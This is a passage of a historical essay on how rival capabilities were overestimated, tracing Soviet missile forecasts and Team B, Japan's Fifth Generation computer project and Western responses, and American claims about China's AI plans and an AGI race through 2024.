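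George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, rejected Wohlstetter's argument in The New York Review of Books in 1979. His main evidence was weapons that Wohlstetter had not counted. In the 1960s Pentagon officials repeatedly warned that the Soviets were building a nationwide defense against ballistic missiles. They pointed to sites near Leningrad, which the Soviets abandoned, and then to a larger network that the CIA eventually judged could shoot down only aircraft. The supposed defenses helped justify missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, which the United States began deploying in 1970. Garthoff confirms that late-1960s intelligence estimates described a possible Soviet system of up to 7,000 defensive launchers. A 1974 agreement limited the Soviets to 100 launchers.

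Kistiakowsky showed that Americans exaggerated some Soviet weapons in the same years that they underestimated others. But he also wrote that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the official "worst case". That was wrong for missile launchers, and he conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM program for several years. Wohlstetter concluded, more modestly, that officials sometimes guess too high, sometimes guess too low, and sometimes get it right.

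He also denied that a high estimate must lead to a buildup. McNamara had cited the growing Soviet missile force as a reason not to build a large missile defense, because the Soviets could overwhelm it. Paul Warnke, a former defense official, objected to the argument on different grounds in 1975. According to his grandson's account in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), Warnke did not dispute the numbers but thought a lead in nuclear weapons had no military or political use, so falling behind was no reason to build more. If he was right, better forecasts would not have settled what the United States should do.

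### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics of the intelligence agencies could point to a decade of forecasts that had been too low. Many of these critics also opposed détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that independent experts prepare a competing assessment of the Soviet threat. According to the Wikipedia article *Team B*, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused because he doubted that a temporary group could do better than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

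Historians often describe the exercise as an attempt by President Ford's administration to placate opponents of a second SALT treaty. A 2022 Wilson Center working paper places it within a longer dispute over how to write the estimates. That dispute began in 1960 and had already led Colby to abolish the office that drafted them.

Three outside panels examined Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" now usually means the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and William Van Cleave, a defense academic. Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz were advisers. Nitze had directed the drafting of NSC 68 and served on the Gaither committee in 1957. The official estimators, who became Team A, worked under Howard Stoertz, who had written the CIA's 1968 paper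 on the missile gap.

Both teams had access to the same intelligence, so they disagreed mainly about how to interpret it. Since about 1960, the estimates had generally treated Soviet nuclear forces as a deterrent and a way to support foreign policy. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B said the estimators had fallen into "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. In its view, they measured weapons carefully but neglected Soviet history and military writing, and they missed the overall purpose of the weapons programs because they looked at each one separately. This was a fair description of what had gone wrong in the 1960s. Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, agrees that the low ICBM forecasts came partly from a mistaken idea of what the Soviets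 would consider enough. The CIA had made a similar mistake in 1947, when its analysts preferred geological tables to a well-placed informant.

But Team B then used its own view of Soviet intentions to fill gaps in the evidence about Soviet weapons. The clearest case concerned American missile submarines, the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack because the Soviets had great difficulty hearing them. Team B had no evidence that the Soviets had deployed an effective way of finding the submarines without sound. It found it puzzling that no such system had appeared, since the Soviets had worked hard on the problem and badly needed a solution, and it reasoned that they might have deployed one that American intelligence had not recognized.

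Team B treated the lack of evidence as a possible sign of hidden Soviet success, much as the Air Force had done with missing launch sites in 1960. On that reasoning, failing to find a system could not count against the theory. The Soviet navy experimented with sensors that detected a submarine's wake, but there is no good evidence that it could reliably track American missile submarines.

### How Team B's claims held up

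After most of the records were declassified, Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong. The Wikipedia article gives two examples. Team B described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, but its growth was slowing towards stagnation. Team B also expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235.

The larger claim, that the Soviets sought a force able to win a nuclear war, is harder to test. Soviet officers wrote about fighting and winning such a war, and Soviet plans for Europe included striking first if a Western attack seemed imminent. Pipes and his colleagues were right that many Americans had paid too little attention to this. Kistiakowsky replied that the boasts were largely domestic propaganda and that Soviet leaders knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. A country can also prepare to fight a nuclear war without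 expecting to gain by starting one.

Team B's defenders emphasize its criticism of method more than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and says that some of the habits Team B identified still distort American assessments. The CIA's draft memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) considered whether to treat Team B's report as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

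In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Intelligence Committee approved of asking outsiders to review the estimates and accepted some of the criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the panel on objectives had been drawn from only one part of the range of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of producing an alternative to the one for 1976. A panel chosen this way could expose assumptions that made the estimates too low, but it was unlikely to notice any that made them too high. Despite the panel's faults, the committee concluded that the agencies' estimates still needed improvement.

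### The case for rearmament

Accounts of the secret exercise reached the press before the public could see either team's work. The Senate committee called these accounts garbled and one-sided, and could not determine who had leaked them. Nitze and Pipes were by then prominent in the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher military spending and against the SALT II treaty.

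The campaign's most effective idea was the "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles would supposedly be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Garthoff calls this the second missile gap and traces it partly to the low forecasts of the 1960s, which made the real buildup more alarming when it came. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how Americans in the mid-1970s saw a Soviet ICBM force that had caught up in warheads and was adding about 500 a year. Some intelligence projections went as high as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. When the two countries exchanged figures for an arms treaty in 1990, the Soviets declared about 6,600.

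Looking only at land-based missiles also made the American position seem worse than it was. The United States still had more strategic warheads in total, and more of its forces could survive an attack, largely because so many were on submarines. Podvig's research in Soviet records indicates that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike.

Ronald Reagan made the window of vulnerability an issue in his 1980 presidential campaign, and several people from Team B, including Pipes, joined or advised his administration. Pipes defended the exercise in *Team B* (1986), presenting it as part of the shift in American strategy away from relying on mutual destruction. As evidence of the shift, he cited Reagan's defense secretary, who had said that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved to be impeached.

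Team B's contribution to the rearmament itself is uncertain. The Soviet missile buildup was real, and the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 persuaded many people who had never heard of Team B to support rearmament. President Carter was increasing military spending before Reagan took office. Team B's main effect was probably to make a hostile reading of Soviet aims respectable among officials and politicians, by giving them an assessment from people who had seen the secret evidence.

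### Correcting for the last mistake

Several of these errors were partly reactions to earlier ones. Wohlstetter thought that the inflated ICBM forecasts after Sputnik were a response to an underestimate, since the agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did. Embarrassment over the missile gap then encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s, which gave Team B its best argument.

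Discounting the 1960s forecasts to allow for past exaggeration would have made them worse. Someone who halved the 1964 estimate for that reason would have expected the Soviets to have 200 to 350 ICBMs in 1970, when they had 1,371. Even during the missile gap, the agencies did not exaggerate everything. In February 1960, when their ICBM forecasts were far too high, they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but the Soviets built 709.

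The 1960 ICBM forecast was too high and the 1964 forecast too low, but analysts produced both in a similar way. They could not know what the Soviets would build several years ahead, so they estimated it from what they thought the Soviets needed. In 1960 they assumed a force large enough to cripple American bomber bases, and in 1964 one just large enough to deter an attack. Raising or lowering the forecast would not have corrected either assumption.

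In 1974 Wohlstetter warned that it would be unfortunate if Americans now swung from understatement to the opposite extreme. According to the Wikipedia article, the CIA reviewed its assessments from 1974 to 1986 in 1989 and found that it had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat every year.

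## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American and British response, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 the Japanese government held a conference to present its plans for a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason, understand speech and translate languages. Foreign researchers, officials and companies soon used the project to argue for AI programmes of their own. This was the first large argument for speeding up AI. American analysts in the Cold War had to guess what the Soviet Union planned to build, but these advocates knew what Japan intended because it had published its plans. Many of them treated the intention as evidence that Japan could do it.

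### What Japan announced

The first four generations of computers had differed mainly in their electronics, from vacuum tubes to transistors to ever denser chips, but the fifth was meant to differ in what it did. In April 1982, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the Japanese computer manufacturers set up a research institute, ICOT, to develop the fifth generation within about ten years.

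ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes a bet on two techniques, logic programming and parallel processing. An ordinary program lists the steps the computer must take, whereas a logic program lists facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions. Given the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and the rule that anything inside a place is also inside whatever contains that place, the computer can conclude that Kyoto is in Asia. Each application of a rule is one logical inference. Parallel processing divides a job among many processors working at once. It suits logic programs in principle, because a computer can often follow several chains of inference independently.

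According to Lehmann-Haupt (1983), a reviewer for The New York Times, existing machines performed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the Fifth Generation machines were supposed to reach 100 million to a billion. Engineers could plan for that kind of improvement. But a fast machine would still need the right facts and rules, and nobody knew how to write down the enormous amount of everyday knowledge people use to understand a conversation.

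Japan also hoped to gain prestige. Looking back at a report he had written ten years earlier, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) recalled that the project was meant to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas. This gave Japan a reason to choose an ambitious goal and publicize it widely.

### Feigenbaum's warning

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983. They warned that the new machines would make knowledge as important a form of wealth as land, labour or capital had been, and that the United States might become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society". They wanted a national centre for knowledge technology. Lehmann-Haupt reports that they also thought that even if Japan missed its main goals, it would probably achieve enough to make competing with it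 pointless. On that view, only a near-total failure by Japan could have proved the warning wrong.

Feigenbaum had visited the Japanese project and knew it well, but he also stood to gain a good deal from an American response. He was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing an illness, and he had helped found a company, Teknowledge, to sell them. Teknowledge later won money from the American programme, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. Roland and Shiman write that other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", while Congress took the warning very seriously.

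John McCarthy (1983), another leading AI researcher, had also visited ICOT. In a review that Reason magazine published the following April, he wrote that the institute had about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and borrowed from companies for three years. He thought they would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programs, which was straightforward engineering. But he considered the larger goals vague, and thought some of them depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. McCarthy's own field was giving computers common sense, and when he asked who at ICOT was working on it, the answer was no one.

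McCarthy complained that Western scientists were spurring on their governments by describing the project as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He himself wanted research money to go to scientists who proposed their own projects, but anyone could check what he said about ICOT's staff.

### What the evidence showed

No working Fifth Generation computer existed in 1983, so the evidence for the threat was the project's plan and budget, and Japan's record in other industries.

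Any estimate of the total budget was partly a guess, because ICOT had divided the project into three stages and the government would set the funding for each one according to the results of the last. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, nevertheless wrote in September 1982 that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. The project eventually cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). DARPA spent more than twice that on the programme Kahn was proposing.

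Japan's industrial record was better evidence. Its companies had taken the lead in making cars and overtaken American firms in memory chips within about a decade. In a paper from the early years of the American response, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), Carl A. Miller wrote that experience in other industries "leads one to worry about the outcome". Kahn made the same comparison. So did Anthony Battista, a senior congressional aide, who told DARPA's director in April 1983 to look at what the Japanese had done to the American car industry.

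This record showed that Japanese companies could make a known product better and more cheaply than their competitors, and that government and industry could work together for years. It was a good reason to expect strong competition in computer hardware, but weak evidence that 40 young engineers would solve problems that AI researchers everywhere had failed to solve. Many readers of China's 2017 AI plan later similarly treated a published goal as an expected result.

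Officials could get better evidence by visiting Japan, as Kahn, DARPA's director Robert Cooper and others did. According to Roland and Shiman, the visitors concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI and were taking the wrong technical path.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent $1.0 billion on it in ten years, on top of its existing computer research. The programme's aim was machine intelligence, and DARPA promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

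Kahn had wanted something like it anyway. He believed that budget cuts in the 1970s had left American computer scientists short of money, and that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress. He took the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its project, and Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence. Kahn's first written proposal, a year later, asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. In his next draft, of May 1983, he changed the rival to the Soviet Union but kept the same three main areas of research. His choice of research therefore probably didn't depend on which country was the rival.

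DARPA made much more of Japan when it needed votes in Congress. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said that he had used the argument unabashedly in private talks with members of Congress. He had gone to Japan, he said, specifically to gather material for it. This is a clear case of selective evidence. Cooper could truthfully describe a large, well-organised Japanese project, but Congress also needed to know that he had concluded it was not much of a threat.

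Cooper did not create the alarm, though. Battista had accused DARPA of being indifferent to the Japanese, and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper requested for the first year. Some scientists were also sincerely worried, including Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT. He thought Japan would take American advances to market first, and lobbied company presidents and the Pentagon. President Reagan, who signed the programme's funding into law that December, was already expanding the defence budget rapidly for reasons that had little to do with Japan.

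Roland and Shiman attribute Strategic Computing to a combination of four things: Kahn's ideas, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese announcement, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess what would have happened if any one had been missing. Their account suggests that DARPA would have sought more money for computing anyway, and that fear of Japan helped it get a large sum quickly.

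### MCC and Alvey

American companies organized their own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a jointly owned research company, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen members. Over the next eight years the members put about $300 million into its work on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. In 1984 Congress cut the antitrust damages that participants in such ventures could face to a third of the usual level.

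Japan influenced the founding of MCC more than the origins of Strategic Computing, but the companies that founded MCC were worried about more than the Fifth Generation. They were already losing sales to Japanese chipmakers, which was evidence of a real threat, and they wanted to respond to the joint research that had helped those chipmakers advance. The Pentagon had started a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the Japanese government announced its AI plans, and American firms founded another research cooperative in 1982.

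Britain considered joining the Japanese project and sent a delegation of officials, academics and businesspeople to the 1981 conference, but collaboration seemed possible only in narrow areas. The government then set up the Alvey programme, which *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) describes as a five-year, £350 million effort due to end in June 1988. A minister told Parliament that two government departments and the national science research council jointly funded the programme, and that companies and universities did the research together (Hansard, 1988).

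Of the three responses, Alvey followed the Japanese announcement most directly. But British computing had older problems: ICL, the country's largest computer company, had been negotiating with Fujitsu to ensure its survival, and the government had withdrawn support for AI research at most universities after a scathing official review in 1973. AI, which Alvey called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", was only one of the programme's four main subjects, which also included software engineering and chip design. The Japanese project gave ministers a reason to act when they did, but much of the work they funded would have been just as useful if Japan had never mentioned AI.

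### What the project delivered

ICOT built the machines it had planned. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's Information Processing Society, lists five models of "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors, and calls the system the fastest of its kind in the world. ICOT says the project achieved its initial goal and ended successfully in March 1993, after eleven years.

That is true only if the goal was a fast parallel computer for logic programs. The project did not produce a computer that could converse, or one that companies wanted to buy. ICOT had put most of its effort into hardware and programming languages and did little direct research on AI, as McCarthy had noticed early on.

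On June 5, 1992, the New York Times ran a report under a headline calling the project Japan's "lost generation". The report, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. It added that the computer industry had moved in a different direction, and that Japan's willingness to stick to a long-term plan, which had frightened foreigners, had become a weakness. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that people had first criticised it as reckless and now criticised it for failing to achieve such grand goals.

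The public estimate of the project fell about ten years after the announcement, when the project was almost over. Cooper and Kahn had reached a similar conclusion before Congress approved Strategic Computing, and McCarthy's doubts had been in print since 1984. The evidence for a lower estimate was available early, but the people who knew it best either didn't publicize it or had much smaller audiences than Feigenbaum.

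Feigenbaum later found Japanese strength in AI outside ICOT. In March 1992 a panel he chaired visited 19 Japanese sites for the study *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993). According to the Stanford University News Service, he reported that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and were introducing them "without endless analysis and discussion". One company, Sekisui, estimated that its system was saving about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum had been right that Japanese industry would adopt expert systems, but the companies were using an existing technique that did not require a Fifth Generation computer.

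### What became of the responses

Strategic Computing did not achieve machine intelligence either. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and from the late 1980s it focused instead on very fast computers for scientific calculation. The programme ended in June 1993, three months after ICOT's. Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed it end. DARPA had also bought specialised AI computers for its researchers just as the field was switching to ordinary workstations.

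Some parts of the programme worked well. The navy adopted the battle management software. By 1989 a speech system could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, although such systems still did not work in noisy places such as cockpits. A planning program called DART helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman repeat, without endorsing it, a claim that DART alone repaid all the programme's spending on AI.

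ICOT fell short because of its own technical choices, which American visitors had identified before the American response began, not because of Strategic Computing. A supporter of the response could still argue that it made the threat recede, since America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these years. Strategic Computing may have contributed to that lead, along with many other programmes and companies.

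### The case for the spending

A more modest defence is that the money paid for useful research, whatever Japan was doing. Roland and Shiman broadly agree, judging that Strategic Computing probably spent its funds as well as any government research programme and better than most. Unlike missiles built to match an imaginary Soviet force, speech recognition and parallel computing are valuable to a country whether or not a rival is close behind.

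This defence supports spending public money on computer science. It does not show that the estimate of Japan was reasonable, because a billion dollars of research will usually produce something useful, whatever the reason for spending it. The Fifth Generation project has the same defence, since The New York Times credited it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Nor does it show that this was the best use of the money. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support, and wonders what might have happened if the programme had backed networking instead. (The example cuts both ways, since the web evidently did not need the money.)

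Raising so much money also affected the research. Kahn thought it impossible to say in advance what the work would produce, but Cooper needed definite military products to persuade Congress to pay for it. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on one of IBM's most important computers, warned in a 1984 review for the Pentagon that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what was achievable. He feared it would waste the time of a generation of the best young scientists. The fate of the vehicle and the pilot's assistant suggests that his warning had some merit.

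Kahn's argument that American researchers had more good ideas than money did not depend on Japan. Congress could have judged it on its merits and later asked whether the research had been worth the money, though it might have given him much less. DARPA instead promised intelligent machines that would beat a foreign rival. When neither the machines nor the rival appeared, Congress never asked for an account of the billion dollars. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require one whenever it funds a project this large.

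## China's AI plans and the call for an AGI "Manhattan Project", 2017 to 2024

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Many Americans read it much as an earlier generation had read Japan's Fifth Generation plan. Some went further and said that China was racing to build AGI, although building AGI was not one of the plan's goals. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

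### What the plan set out

The State Council set three deadlines, which appear as follows in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and some technologies leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
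| 2030 | World-leading across theory, technology and applications | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The sums are targets for the size of an industry, not government budgets, although American readers sometimes took them as a sign of how much Beijing would spend.

China's 2017 AI plan acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. The plan also noted that China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents, and its drafters believed the country led in speech and image recognition.

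China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan describes mostly civilian uses of AI, in factories, hospitals, courts and care for an aging population. But it also calls for using AI to strengthen national defense and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. An American official could reasonably read this as a bid for strategic advantage.

### Each country's plan as the other's evidence

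The State Council justified the plan partly by arguing that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy and were trying to take the lead, so China had to do the same. The United States was the obvious example. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) points out that the Obama administration had published three reports on AI in late 2016, including a national research strategy. A press report reposted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to the American reports (CNAS, 2018). The think tank had already publicized an opinion article on the resemblance, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017).

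Americans then cited the Chinese plan as a reason for the United States to do more, so each government could truthfully say it was responding to the other.

Many accounts also credit AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in May 2017. An article on the think tank's site, CNAS (2017), called these matches a second "Sputnik moment", this time for China, and Quartz reported that the defeats played a role in the plan. Both relied on The New York Times, whose sources were two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government. So the story has fewer independent sources than there are accounts of it.

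It is still plausible, at least for the first match. By the time of the second, China was already preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative, according to a New York Times report from that May, excerpted on Slashdot. Gregory Allen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, emphasizes the match against Lee. He thinks China learned from it that AI would be critical to economic and military power, and that China was behind.

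### How Washington read it

Americans reacted quickly, and began arguing about Chinese AI budgets before there was a reliable estimate of them. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) acknowledged that nobody had comprehensive figures, but said that China apparently intended to spend "much, much more" than the United States on AI research. It contrasted this with the Trump administration's attempts to cut government science spending.

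Specialists in Chinese policy documents were calmer. The 2018 press report compared the plan to the Apollo program, but Creemers, Triolo and colleagues titled the opening section of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". Laskai, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, found the plan strong on vision but short on concrete detail. In February 2018, New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* criticized "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States.

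The plan was still important. Allen thought it posed a credible threat to American leadership, but also said plainly that China remained behind overall. Someone who quoted only the part about the threat would have been using evidence selectively.

Technology companies soon found the plan useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Facial recognition was one of the few fields in which the Chinese plan itself claimed a lead, so his example had some basis. It was also a convenient one for a company facing regulation. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has also financed some of the organizations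 it discusses, and its article draws on a paper, written partly by the same people, that criticizes the idea of a race.)

### What Altman told intelligence officials

In the summer of 2017, around the time of China's announcement, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

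When the officials asked for evidence, Altman replied, "I've heard things." Farrow and Marantz report that he repeated the claim at several meetings. After one meeting, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* reports that intelligence officials investigated and found no sign of such a project. One of them concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

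Altman said he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way, which leaves open whether he described them similarly. After someone attacked his home, he also called the whole profile "incendiary" in a statement covered in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

Some retellings go further than the official did. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up. But Altman could have used a rumor as a sales pitch without inventing it, and there were plenty of rumors about Chinese AI in 2017. He may have heard an excited description of the State Council's plan and believed it. The account also depends on people's memories of conversations nearly nine years earlier.

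Other evidence makes the "sales pitch" reading more likely. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that Altman had compared AI to the Manhattan Project since before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. According to Marantz, Altman presented China as the enemy when the subject was national security and Google when it was business.

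In 2017, OpenAI executives also discussed how rivalry between countries might bring in money. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told The New Yorker that one proposal, called the "countries plan", was meant to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because not doing so would seem dangerous. The company dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting. Greg Brockman, who proposed it, says he was not serious. Clark later helped found Anthropic, a competitor, but Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on ethics, also remembers the discussions as serious.

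If the account is right, Altman offered no evidence at all, so the problem was not selective evidence. Intelligence officials were also an unusually bad audience for such a claim because, unlike most members of Congress and newspaper readers, they could check it.

### How much was China spending?

The most common figures in the argument were about money, and one of the best known was $70 billion a year. It seems to come from a July 2018 speech by Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's head of intelligence. She estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. The $70 billion sounds like a Chinese government budget when it is quoted without explaining that it was a forecast and that it covered total spending, not just government research.

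In December 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, an estimate of what the Chinese government spent on AI research and development. They used published Chinese budgets, research statistics and grant records to estimate what share of each kind of funding probably went to AI. Where the records were incomplete, they used a low and a high assumption, which produced a wide range. Military research was especially hard to estimate because China publishes so little about it.

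They estimated the 2018 total at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion for civilian and military research combined. They had low to moderate confidence in this range, but were more confident that the true figure was not in the tens of billions. The top of the range is less than an eighth of $70 billion. They also judged that the Chinese total was the same order of magnitude as what the US government planned to spend in 2020.

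Acharya and Arnold refuted the use of totals like Jamieson's to show that the Chinese government was outspending the American one many times over. They did not exactly refute her total itself, because it also included spending by Chinese companies, which was heavy too. CSET had little inclination to play down China. Transformer notes that several of the people who later designed American chip export controls had worked there.

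Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that China was spending "three times more" than the United States on AI. Transformer does not explain how he arrived at the number. An honest comparison can produce a ratio of about three, depending on what it includes. The US government reported about $1 billion a year of unclassified AI research spending in 2015 and 2016. Acharya and Arnold's CSET range for Chinese government spending in 2018 is two to eight times as large, but it includes an estimate for the military, while the US figure excludes classified research. Counting private money puts the United States ahead. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than the top of the CSET range.

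Wang may have been comparing particular budgets, perhaps military ones, but a legislator who heard only "three times more" could not tell which. Wang's company sold AI services to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million deal from it in 2022.

Since money is only an input, CSET's lower figure for Chinese spending didn't prove that the United States was comfortably ahead either.

### From the 2021 commission to "Situational Awareness"

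The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, published its final report in 2021. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", but of those three, only progress is evidence of capability.

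The commission asked for much more federal research funding, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. It also wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

It is hard to say how much of that increase was due to claims about China. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a defense department would probably have wanted to spend more on AI after that regardless of what its rivals did. The commission had a clearer influence on export controls. Jason Matheny, who had worked on AI policy at the commission, was one of several officials behind the restrictions on advanced chips that the Biden administration announced in October 2022. Those restrictions were meant mainly to slow China down,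 so people who feared a Chinese lead did not always conclude that America should go faster.

In the following years the argument shifted from AI in general to AGI. Some people in Washington came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar program to build computing and power capacity.

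Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. That is almost the reverse of what Altman reportedly told the intelligence officials in 2017. Aschenbrenner's case depended on a forecast that Chinese leaders would pursue AGI with everything they had once they understood what it could do. The fact that China had no such program yet could not refute this forecast. But the forecast leaves open whether a very public American race would make Chinese leaders understand sooner. Shortly after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, which invests mostly in energy, chips and data centers. He stood to gain if people believed him, although he could equally well have invested that way because he believed the forecast himself.

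Opponents of regulation used a simpler version of this argument. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". To support that claim, the firm would have needed to show how much the tests would slow American companies and how close Chinese companies were.

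### The recommendation of November 2024

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body, reports to Congress every year on relations with China. The top recommendation in its 2024 report was that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission also wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI systems to the military.

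The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report on the day it came out and published his findings in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In 793 pages he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all of them in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. As evidence about China's intentions, the report offered mainly these two points:

- The Communist Party has long said that it wants China to lead the world in AI.
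- China wants an AI industry that can withstand American attempts to contain it.

Both are true, but neither is about AGI. Lovely asked why the commission had left out solid evidence for Helberg's statement, if there was any. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Reuters had printed the statement without questioning it, and far more people would read the short news story than the report.

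Lovely also found mistakes that suggested the commissioners did not know the subject well. They referred to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and described OpenAI as a model. They defined AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best of them, which left the program's goal unclear. These errors are embarrassing, but they do not show that the commission was wrong about China.

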